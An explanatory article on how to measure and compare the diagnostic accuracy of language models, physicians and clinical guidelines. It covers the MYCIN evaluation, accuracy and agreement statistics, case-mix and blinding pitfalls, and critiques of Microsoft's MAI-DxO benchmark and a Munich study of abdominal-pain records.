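# Comparing language models with physicians and clinical guidelines: how to measure diagnostic accuracy, and what goes wrong

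## How a model, a doctor and a guideline can be put to the same test

A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous quantities of text to produce text. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Patients describe their symptoms to these programs, doctors consult them about cases, and a growing number of studies compare them with physicians. Other studies measure them against clinical guidelines, the recommendations that medical societies and health agencies publish on how to recognise and treat a condition. The results range from clear superiority over doctors to dangerous failure. Much of that range comes from which cases the researchers chose, what they counted as the right answer, what they let the doctors look up and how they marked the responses.

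Testing diagnostic computing on patients' cases is an old idea. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, 2026) trace it to a paper in *Science* by Robert Ledley, a dentist who had turned to computing, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist. Difficult cases have been the usual test ever since. In another paper from the same period, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (1959), Ledley and Lusted cautioned that few studies had appeared and that the methods still needed much testing under practical conditions.

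### Diagnosis, triage and management

Diagnosis means naming the disease behind a patient's findings. Doctors usually work from a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain those findings. Triage means deciding how urgently the patient needs care, and management means choosing the tests and treatments. Someone can do one of these well and another badly for the same patient.

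*Computer-assisted diagnosis*, an early test of ChatGPT, used 45 vignettes (written case descriptions prepared for teaching or testing), divided equally among emergencies, non-urgent cases and cases suitable for self-care. One described a four-year-old boy with bloody diarrhoea who had eaten a hamburger at a county fair. The correct diagnosis was haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a dangerous complication of some gut infections that damages the kidneys and blood. ChatGPT suggested contaminated food and advised contacting the paediatrician or going to urgent care or an emergency room as soon as possible. The study scored the diagnosis as wrong and the triage as correct.

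Headlines often treat different tasks as the same. A press release for the study by Brodeur and colleagues announced that the model had beaten doctors in "emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model and the doctors had written second-opinion lists of possible diagnoses. The study did not test them on real-time decisions or on managing the patients.

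### The MYCIN evaluation

Twenty years after Ledley and Lusted's proposal, a Stanford group ran a comparison whose design still holds up well. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN, a program that applied hundreds of hand-written rules to choose drugs for infections. The management task was to prescribe for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, before the laboratory had identified the microbe.

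A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. They had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case, and no more than three viral ones. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a clinical summary of each case. The human prescribers could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital had actually given brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists then wrote their own prescription for each case and judged each of the ten as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The judges saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that a computer had written any of them.

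| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first in the judges' ratings, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. It tied with three of the specialists and the hospital's own doctors on the number of missed microbes. The hospital's doctors achieved this by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, six of which needed one drug or none. Which prescriber was best therefore depends on whether the right answer is one that kills the microbe or one that satisfies an expert who also cares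 about needless drugs.

MYCIN's 65% also shouldn't be compared with 100%, because the judges disagreed with one another so often that no prescriber could have come near that score. In one of its three failures, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the eight judges had done, but the other four wanted a second drug and rejected its choice.

### What the contestants have to share

Yu and colleagues gave all their contestants nearly everything in common. A shared protocol fixes the following for everyone who takes the test:

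- the cases, and who picks them
- the information about each case, and in whose words
- the resources allowed, such as textbooks, search engines, guidelines and time
- the reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the right answer
- the form of the answer: one diagnosis, a ranked list, a prescription, a level of urgency
- the scoring rule, often a rubric, a written scheme that assigns points to parts of an answer
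- the adjudicators, the people or models who decide whether an answer matches the reference standard

Suzuki (2006), in *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, recommends giving two tests to the same individuals, because otherwise one test may be given to people who are easier to diagnose. Brodeur and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the newer o1-preview, on the same 70 cases. The models did equally well on 48, o1-preview did better on 17 and GPT-4 did better on 5, so the difference between them comes from 22 cases that a reader could inspect. Because recruiting doctors is harder than running a model, some studies take the physician baseline, the doctors' score, from earlier work (historical comparators) instead of testing doctors alongside the model (concurrent comparators). Any difference in instructions or marking between the two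 studies can then be mistaken for a difference in skill.

Small changes to the information in a vignette can make it a different diagnostic problem. One vignette in *Computer-assisted diagnosis* originally included an electrocardiogram with the typical signs of a heart attack. The investigators removed all test results and rewrote the story as a patient would tell it, which left chest pain, sweating and breathlessness. In a vignette about a boy with bloody diarrhoea, they also dropped the mild anaemia, one of the few clues that separated his condition from ordinary food poisoning. The shortened version is a fair test of what a worried parent might get from ChatGPT, but it would be unfair to compare ChatGPT's answer with that of a doctor who had read the original.

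*Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* (Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett) lists biopsy, surgery, autopsy and long-term follow-up as suitable reference standards. Many studies have to use a weaker standard, which can make a test look better as well as worse. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a genetic test for whooping cough that detected 10 of 27 true cases, or 37%. The traditional bacterial culture detected eight of the 27. When the culture alone was the reference standard, the genetic test found five of those eight cases and its measured sensitivity rose to 62.5%, because both methods tended to miss the same difficult patients. Incorporation bias is a related error that arises when the judgement of the model, doctor or guideline being tested helped to form the reference standard.

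### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The MSD Manuals' *Interpretation of a hypothetical leukocyte esterase (LE) test result* gives an example with 1,000 women, 300 of whom have a urinary tract infection. A urine test is positive in 213 of the 300, a sensitivity of 71%, and negative in 595 of the other 700, a specificity of 85%.

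Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, since a test that is always positive has perfect sensitivity. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be even less informative. Kohn and colleagues point out that if one person in a thousand has a disease, a test that is always negative is 99.9% accurate. Sensitivity and specificity can also be used to measure triage. A program with low sensitivity for emergencies advises too little urgency (under-triage), and one with low specificity advises too much (over-triage). Sending everybody to hospital would avoid under-triage completely but cause over-triage.

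Ranked lists of diagnoses need another measure. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis comes first, and top-k accuracy is the share in which it appears among the first k. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The right diagnosis came first in 52% of them and appeared somewhere in the list in 78.3%. When the adjudicators also accepted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful, the same answers scored 97.9%. A doctor who had to commit to one disease should be compared with the 52% figure. A longer list can raise a top-k score but never lower it, although in a clinic each extra suspected disease may lead to another scan or blood test.

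Cohen's kappa measures how far two adjudicators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors mark 100 answers, each passes 50, and they agree on 88. Two people who passed half the answers at random would agree half the time, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.76. If each doctor instead passes 90 and they still agree on 88, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. Brodeur and colleagues found a similar pattern when two doctors marked a model's choice of the next diagnostic test. The doctors agreed on 87% of the cases, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly all the choices were good. The 87% is therefore weak evidence that the doctors could tell a good choice from a bad one, although the low kappa does not show that they marked carelessly.

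### Three uses of a guideline

Guidelines often contain a rule that anyone can apply. For example, official guidance in England and Wales used a 10% risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years as the threshold for offering statins, drugs that lower cholesterol (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*).

Researchers can use this rule as the answer key. A doctor or model that offers a statin to a patient at 12% is then scored as right, and one that withholds it is scored as wrong. Such a study measures guideline concordance, which is agreement with the published text. It cannot show that a doctor or model did better than the guideline, because the guideline scores 100% by definition.

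Researchers can also test the guideline alongside the doctor and the model. Someone applies its 10% threshold mechanically to every patient, and the researchers check all three sets of choices against something independent, such as who went on to have a heart attack. Or they can give the guideline to the doctor and the model as an aid, and measure how well each uses it. If only one of them gets the guideline, the study compares one with the guideline to the other without it.

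A doctor may have good reason to depart from a guideline. A patient with a 12% cardiovascular risk who is dying of cancer has little to gain from a statin, which prevents heart attacks over a decade. Another patient may have had muscle damage on statins, or may not want them. The risk figure is also an estimate, and Usher-Smith and colleagues show that people close to a threshold are the most likely to be put on the wrong side of it. Guidelines also go out of date. In one of the MYCIN cases, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent specialist journals and in no textbook. But doctors also depart from guidelines out of habit or ignorance, and a study that uses the guideline as its answer key cannot separate these departures from the justified ones.

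### Case mix

The same diagnostic test can look excellent or mediocre depending on which patients are tested. The range of diseases, severities and healthy people in a test set is called the case mix, or the spectrum in research on diagnostic tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, who have bone or joint problems. Another study uses the test in the general population, where mild infections are common and other illnesses resemble them. The last three rows of the table show each study's result applied to 1,000 patients of a family doctor, 100 of whom have a bacterial infection.

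| | Clinic patients against orthopaedic patients | General population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| Infected patients who test positive | 97 | 72 |
| Uninfected patients who test positive | 27 | 72 |
| Chance that a positive result is correct | 78% | 50% |

A doctor who trusted the first study would expect about four in five positive results to be correct, but in practice one in two would be.

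A test can seem more accurate than it is when studied only in people who are clearly ill or clearly healthy. Jaeschke and colleagues recount that carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood, was raised in 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer and much lower in healthy people. When later studies included earlier-stage cancers and other bowel diseases, accuracy fell sharply and doctors stopped using the protein for diagnosis. Leaving out unclear cases can also inflate accuracy. Kohn and colleagues compare three studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two enrolled patients when it was convenient and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The third enrolled every patient in turn and required the examiner to give an answer even when the image was ambiguous. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

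The size of the effect varies, and it does not always appear. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which recruiting the sick and the healthy separately inflated performance about threefold. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, which pools studies of programs that detect dying bone in the hip, found the reverse. Sensitivity was 95% in the four studies whose comparison patients had other diseases and 89% in the eight that used healthy people. The studies tested different programs on different images, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to check for the effect before assuming it.

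Case mix can lower a language model's score if the cases are hard, or raise it if they are tidy. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had selected and cleaned up many of the commonly used cases. If every patient in a set of diagnostic puzzles has a disease notable enough to publish, the set also cannot be used to measure how often a model diagnoses disease in healthy people.

### Blinding and memorisation

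Blinding means withholding information that could sway people's judgement. Jaeschke and colleagues show why it matters with an experience familiar to doctors. Once a detailed scan has revealed a lump in the lung, they can see it on the plain X-ray they had passed as clear. In a comparison of doctors and models, the adjudicators should also not know whether a doctor or a model wrote each answer. That is hard to arrange, because models have a recognisable style. Brodeur and colleagues checked by asking their two adjudicators to guess. One answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and guessed correctly 15.2% of the time; for the other the figures were 94.4% and 3.1%. Brodeur and colleagues considered the blinding successful, and for most answers it was. But if both percentages refer to all the answers, as they seem to, the first adjudicator guessed on about 16% and was nearly always right.

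Memorisation is a problem that MYCIN's evaluators did not have. A language model learns from much of the public internet, and if that text included a test case and its solution, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. One defence is to use unpublished cases. Brodeur and colleagues had six, which earlier researchers had kept unreleased for this purpose. Another is to compare the model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training text ends. o1-preview found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the older journal cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the percentages imply only about 34 newer cases, so the comparison could have missed even a true gap of twenty points.

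## Microsoft's test on published case puzzles

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly prints difficult hospital cases in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis before the article reveals the answer. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on such cases by supplying the whole presentation at once and accepting a list of diseases. A doctor with a new patient starts with much less information and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 of the journal's cases into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which simulates this process. They used it to compare doctors, language models and their own system, MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator).

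The results became known as ratios of the system's accuracy to the doctors'. In the 2025 preprint, the system was four times as accurate as the doctors. *Science* published a later version on 22 October 2026, and Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reported that the system was more than twice as accurate. The ratio fell because the doctors' score had risen from 20% to 36%, mainly in a group that could look things up, and not because the system had got worse.

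### From a printed case to an interactive one

Nori and colleagues used consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 rather than picking ones that suited their system. Each case opens with two or three sentences. One describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his scans and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The physician or model being tested can then ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order a test, or commit to one diagnosis, which ends the case.

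A language model called the Gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, answers the requests. It is given the complete published case, including the final diagnosis, and a set of rules that physicians devised. It gives a test result only to a contestant who orders that test by name, such as "CBC" (complete blood count) rather than "blood work". It does not interpret results or comment on a contestant's theories, and it reveals a finding that would settle the diagnosis only if the contestant orders the exact test.

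In early trials, doctors and models often asked for information that the published case did not include. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this discouraged reasonable lines of enquiry and revealed that the patient's real doctors had not pursued them. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 real and invented replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed after discussion that none of the eight had revealed the diagnosis.

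Microsoft's test also adds up the cost of each case. Consecutive questions count as one doctor's visit, which costs $300, until the contestant orders a test. A language model converts each test order into American billing codes, and the prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. For the fewer than 2% of orders that fit no code, a model estimates the price.

OpenAI's o3 model, called the Judge, then compares the contestant's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point rubric. The same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it, gets five points. A diagnosis with a missing or slightly wrong detail gets four if the patient's care would be largely unchanged. A diagnosis in the right general category but with a major error gets three. A score of four or five counts as correct.

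MAI-DxO also ran on o3 in the main experiments, so o3 was grading answers from a system built on the same model. To check the Judge's grades, Microsoft's physicians graded 112 diagnoses themselves, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors. They disagreed with the Judge on five and thought its grade was too strict on four of those.

### One case from start to finish

On 26 June 2025 the journal published the case of a 63-year-old woman. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on it the same day, and their transcript marks which findings came from the article and which the Gatekeeper generated. The case opened with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue behind the abdominal organs, in the chest, and around the heart and blood vessels.

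MAI-DxO submitted 15 questions in three rounds. It then proposed an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease as a possible diagnosis and ordered the relevant blood test, which came back normal. Next it proposed Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare condition in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues. It ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a genetic mutation. All three results pointed to that diagnosis, which was correct.

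Of these four results, only the mutation came from the published case. The Gatekeeper invented the other three. The first was the normal blood result that turned MAI-DxO away from its initial hypothesis. The second was the set of X-rays, which showed the symmetrical hardening of the bones that MAI-DxO had just described as highly suggestive. The third was the biopsy report, which contained the pattern of cell markers that MAI-DxO had identified as one that would prove the diagnosis.

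The woman did have the disease, so these invented findings were not misleading. But a real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or come back ambiguous, and real patients often lack a textbook sign. A language model that has been given the diagnosis is likely to write textbook results, which help anyone who suspects the right disease and orders the test for it. Doctors dealt with the same Gatekeeper, so this does not obviously favour the machine over them. It probably raises all contestants' scores above what they would achieve with real patients, most of all for those who order many confirming tests. The physicians who reviewed the 508 replies were looking for leaked clues and results that came too early, so their review did not cover results that were merely too tidy.

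The interactive form is easier than the printed one in at least one way. The journal's presentation usually stops before the decisive test, but a contestant in the benchmark can order it.

### Accuracy and cost in the preprint

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions wrapped around a language model. The model plays five doctors in turn:

- one keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities
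- one chooses up to three tests that would best tell these diseases apart
- one argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that would disprove it
- one objects to expensive tests where a cheaper one would do
- one checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues tried several versions. One tracks its spending and can cancel tests after receiving their prices. The most expensive version runs several panels in parallel, and another panel chooses among their answers.

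| Contestant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 doctors, without reference material | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the other rows cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the mismatch does not inflate their advantage over the doctors. The best doctor scored 41%, below GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than o3.

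Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself. The simulated panel without a budget raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, a gain that was not statistically significant, but it cut costs by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across all models was 11 points.

One case shows how MAI-DxO saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons within the hospital from the start and asked about hand sanitiser. The Gatekeeper, playing the patient, admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

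These costs cover only the steps before the diagnosis. A doctor or model that gives up early with a wrong answer therefore looks cheap, although in real life the wrong treatment and further visits would add to the cost. The doctors spent an average of $2,963 per case and diagnosed one case in five correctly. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that prices also leave out pain, risk and waiting time. The test counts a biopsy from beside the kidney, for example, only by its price.

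The models could also send several questions or test orders together, whereas the doctors generally entered theirs one at a time. Nori and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by making MAI-DxO work one request at a time on the 56 recent cases. Its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991, so its lead did not come from sending requests together.

### Closed books and open books

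In the preprint, Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The rule was justified because the journal's cases are online, and a doctor who searched for a few details might have found the published solution. Some search engines also display answers written by a language model. If the doctors had relied on those answers, the study would have been comparing one AI system with another.

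Doctors normally look up unfamiliar diseases, and the MYCIN evaluation let prescribers consult any textbook. A closed-book rule takes away much of what doctors use for rare diseases, but it affects a language model little because the model has already learned from a great deal of medical text in training.

In the *Science* version, doctors diagnosed 22.3% of the cases without reference material and 36.1% with reference works and the internet, according to *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026). Microsoft had also replaced o3 with GPT-5 in the main experiments. *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026) puts the cost of GPT-5 alone at about $8,400 a case.

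| | Preprint, 2025 | *Science*, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors without reference material | 19.9% | 22.3% |
| Doctors with reference material | not tested | 36.1% |
| Doctors' average cost | $2,963 | $4,725 |
| Language model alone | 78.6% (o3) | 78.9% (GPT-5) |
| Its average cost | $7,850 | about $8,400 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% (with o3) | 83.2% (with GPT-5) |
| Its average cost | $4,735 | $5,431 |

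The machines' scores barely changed between the versions. The score for doctors without reference material rose by 2.4 points. The other 13.8 points of the rise to 36.1% are the difference between doctors with and without reference material in the *Science* version. Access to reference material was therefore associated with a large improvement, about six extra correct diagnoses for every ten that doctors made without it. The gap to MAI-DxO was 61 points for doctors without reference material and 47 points for those with it, a reduction of less than a quarter.

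The whole rise still can't be attributed to books and search engines. The preprint's doctors were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, while Antipov reports that the *Science* version also included emergency doctors. The doctors' average bill also rose by more than half. In the preprint, doctors who spent more tended to be more accurate, so some of the improvement may have come from extra tests. Perhaps the doctors ordered those tests because of something they had looked up, which would make the resulting improvement an effect of the reference material, or perhaps they were more thorough doctors. The 13.8 points measure the effect of the reference material only if the doctors with and without it were otherwise alike and worked on the same cases with the same amount of time.

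With open internet access, doctors could also find the published case or read an AI-written summary, which the ban was meant to prevent. Any doctor who did so would have raised the 36.1% above what doctors can achieve with their books, while the closed-book figure understates it. The 36.1% is the better estimate of how doctors would do in practice, but a test that allowed a fixed library of textbooks and guidelines, without the open web, would give a more accurate one.

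The newer results also complicate the claim that the system saves money. Without a budget, MAI-DxO now cost about $700 more per case than the doctors. Antipov reports that stricter budgets lowered its cost to $2,241 with 80.9% accuracy, and to $1,303 with 79.6%. The larger reduction cut the cost by three-quarters and lost fewer than four points of accuracy. According to Blanco, the results held up or improved when Microsoft switched to the newer GPT-5.5 without changing the panel's method.

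### Puzzles and ordinary patients

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked of the preprint, "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?" The question refers to a saying medical students learn, that hoofbeats should make them think of horses before zebras. It means they should consider common diseases before rare ones, because common diseases are more likely.

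The 304 cases include common diagnoses, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, as well as rare ones, such as a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormone-producing tumour. Taking consecutive cases kept Microsoft's researchers from picking the ones they preferred, but the journal's editors had already made their own selection. A case generally has to teach something to be published, and somebody has to have solved it. Patients whose illness stayed unexplained, or went away before anyone could name it, therefore tend to be left out. Anyone who takes the test can assume, as a family doctor seeing a tired patient cannot, that there is a definite disease to find and that further tests will eventually reveal it.

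None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 people who visit a family doctor have a disease like those in the journal, and that a system correctly diagnoses eight of them. If it also wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it raises about 50 false alarms. The benchmark would give this system a score of 80%, which would not reflect the false alarms or the cost of testing the 990 people.

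The *Science* version added a second test on somewhat more ordinary patients. Antipov reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80.3% of 325 patients who had entered hospital through emergency departments, while the doctors correctly diagnosed 46.8%. Blanco, who links to Microsoft's announcement, gives the same figures, rounded, and says the cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency department records.

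The system led the doctors by 33.5 points here, compared with 47 on the journal cases. Most of the narrowing came from the doctors, who scored 10.7 points higher than on the journal cases, while the system scored 2.9 points lower. This is consistent with the journal cases putting generalists at a particular disadvantage. It also shows that the system's lead does not depend entirely on unusual diseases. The simulated panel seems to have contributed little to that lead, since Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes the panel's gains in emergencies as limited, so the comparison was largely between GPT-5 and the doctors.

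Even so, these patients were ill enough for a hospital to admit them, so the many people whom emergency doctors examine and send home were still missing. Antipov also points out that the system read prepared case histories. It did not have to examine anybody, interpret a scan or deal with a patient who gives incomplete answers.

### Generalists without colleagues

All the doctors in the preprint were generalists, working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a primary care physician who suspects an unusual cancer and refers the patient to a cancer specialist, who arranges the advanced tests and makes the final diagnosis. In the benchmark, contestants can ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, but they can't refer a patient. A generalist who would have made the right referral in practice therefore fails the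 case unless they can name the disease.

The researchers reply that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases. They argue that language models combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth, and they ask whether the models should be compared with one physician or with a hospital-like team. This is a reasonable explanation of why the models do so well, but we still don't know how they would compare with a team, because neither version of the study tested one. The study also didn't give each case to a specialist in the relevant field in either version.

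The generalist baseline is most useful for places where patients can see only a generalist. Nori and colleagues mention remote and poorly equipped settings, where a system that can suggest the right rare disease could be valuable. But the benchmark provides any test that is ordered, while a remote clinic may have neither the scan-guided biopsy nor the genetic analysis that helped confirm Erdheim–Chester disease in the 63-year-old woman.

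The doctors may also have scored lower because they spent little time on each case, an average of 11.8 minutes. There was no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged 36 each. A hospital team might spend days on one such patient. Neither version shows how much better the doctors would have done with fewer cases and a reason to spend longer on each.

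### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues concede that some of the models may have trained on them. Their main safeguard was to set aside the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025. The development team did not see these cases or run any version of the system on them until the design was final. Holding them back also guarded against developers adjusting the system to suit the cases they practised on.

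MAI-DxO with o3 diagnosed 83.9% of the 56 recent cases, compared with 81.9% of all 304. These figures imply about 81.5% on the 248 older cases, so accuracy did not show the drop on newer cases that memorisation would cause.

With only 56 cases, chance could move the 83.9% score by about ten points in either direction, so a small benefit from memorisation could have gone unnoticed. The recent cases may also have been a little easier, which would hide some of the benefit. One of the preprint's captions calls these cases "provably outside the training corpora", but the main text says only that most of them appeared after the models' training data ended, so some may have been in that data. Still, the doctors scored 19.9% on the same 56 cases. Memorisation would have to account for most of that 64-point gap to change the conclusion, and there is no sign of an effect near that size.

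The 56 cases protect less against memorisation with each new model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out after o3, so their training data may include cases that were new to o3.

Antipov notes that all 15 people who wrote the *Science* paper work for Microsoft and own shares in it, and that nobody has yet repeated the results independently. According to Blanco, Microsoft plans to release the code for the Gatekeeper, the Judge and the cost estimates, which would let outsiders test how much the invented findings matter. The company is also preparing a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with MAI-DxO in addition to receiving their usual care. Specialists will then compare the system's conclusions with those the doctors reached independently.

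## Language models and hospital doctors on records of abdominal pain

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) in Munich tested five language models and four doctors on ordinary hospital records of patients with abdominal pain. The doctors averaged 89% and the best model 73%, the opposite of what Microsoft's preprint reported a year later. The researchers concluded that models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. In 2026, a system built on newer models scored 90.4% on the same 80 patients. Some of the 2024 findings therefore apply only to the models of that time, but others are about how to test any model.

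### From hospital records to test cases

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a database of almost 300,000 patients who attended Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Hager and colleagues extracted 2,400 people who had come to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain and turned out to have one of four diseases:

- appendicitis, an inflamed appendix (957 patients)
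- cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (648)
- pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas (538)
- diverticulitis, inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon (257)

*MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024) includes patients based on their discharge diagnosis, which had to list one of the four diseases first, rather than on how their hospital stay began. It excludes anyone with two of the four diseases, and anyone whose history already named the disease, usually because another hospital had diagnosed it. It also excludes patients without a physical examination, laboratory tests or an abdominal scan. It includes the findings from the radiologists' reports but omits the conclusions, which often revealed the diagnosis.

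The test has two versions. In the full-information version, the model receives the history, examination, relevant laboratory results and abdominal scan reports together, and gives a diagnosis. In the step-by-step version, it starts with only the history and can request the examination, particular laboratory tests or a particular scan until it gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. If the hospital never did a requested test, the program replies that the result is unavailable, whereas Microsoft's Gatekeeper can make one up.

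The model is not told in either version that only four diseases are possible. An answer counts as correct if its first diagnosis matches the hospital's, and other medically correct names for the disease are accepted.

### Four doctors and five models

The four doctors were hospitalists, who look after patients in hospital. Three were trainees in Munich with two to four years of experience, and the fourth worked in Delaware and had practised for 29 years. All four took the full-information version. Each diagnosed 100 patients, of whom 20 had a hernia, gastritis, acid reflux or a urinary infection. These 20 were included to keep the doctors from noticing that the other patients all had one of the same four diseases. The comparison uses only those other 80 patients, 20 with each of the four diseases. Each model diagnosed each of these patients 20 times, because its answers varied from run to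 run.

| Correct diagnoses | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Diverticulitis | Pancreatitis | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 96% | 84% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Clinical Camel | 100% | 68% | 50% | 76% | 73% |
| OASST | 100% | 63% | 35% | 79% | 69% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 89% | 62% | 55% | 58% | 66% |
| WizardLM | 100% | 46% | 46% | 74% | 66% |
| Meditron | 99% | 13% | 59% | 84% | 64% |

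Four of the models beat the doctors on appendicitis, the easiest disease to diagnose. In 83% of the appendicitis cases in the full dataset, a radiologist reported that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. The doctors' overall lead came from the other three diseases.

Meditron scored 13% on cholecystitis partly because of how its answers were marked. For most of these patients it answered "gallstones" without mentioning inflammation, which was marked wrong. That is defensible, since many people have gallstones without an inflamed gallbladder. But if Meditron had scored 68% on cholecystitis, as Clinical Camel did, its average would have been about 78%, the highest of the five models. *BRIDGE* (2025), a later collection of tests on medical text, uses the same dataset but lists the four diseases for the model to choose from, so the model can't answer "gallstones". With this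 list, a model that always chose appendicitis would be right for 40% of the 2,400 patients.

Hager and colleagues report that the doctors' lead over every model was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Their calculation compares four doctors with 20 runs of a model on the same 80 patients. The repeated runs rule out one unlucky run as the cause of the gap, but they don't measure how much the gap would change with different patients. The smallest gap, 16 points or about 13 of the 80 patients, is substantial but less certain than the p-value suggests.

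### When the models had to ask for results

Clinical Camel and Meditron could not follow the instructions for the step-by-step version, so only three models were tested on it. The accuracy of those three fell by 11 to 13 points across the 2,400 patients, with the four diseases weighted equally.

| | Full information | Step by step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |
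| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |

Part of the fall came from tests the models didn't request. The models ordered pancreatic enzymes, a standard blood test for pancreatitis, for only 50% to 57% of the patients who had the disease. They often gave a diagnosis without asking for an abdominal scan.

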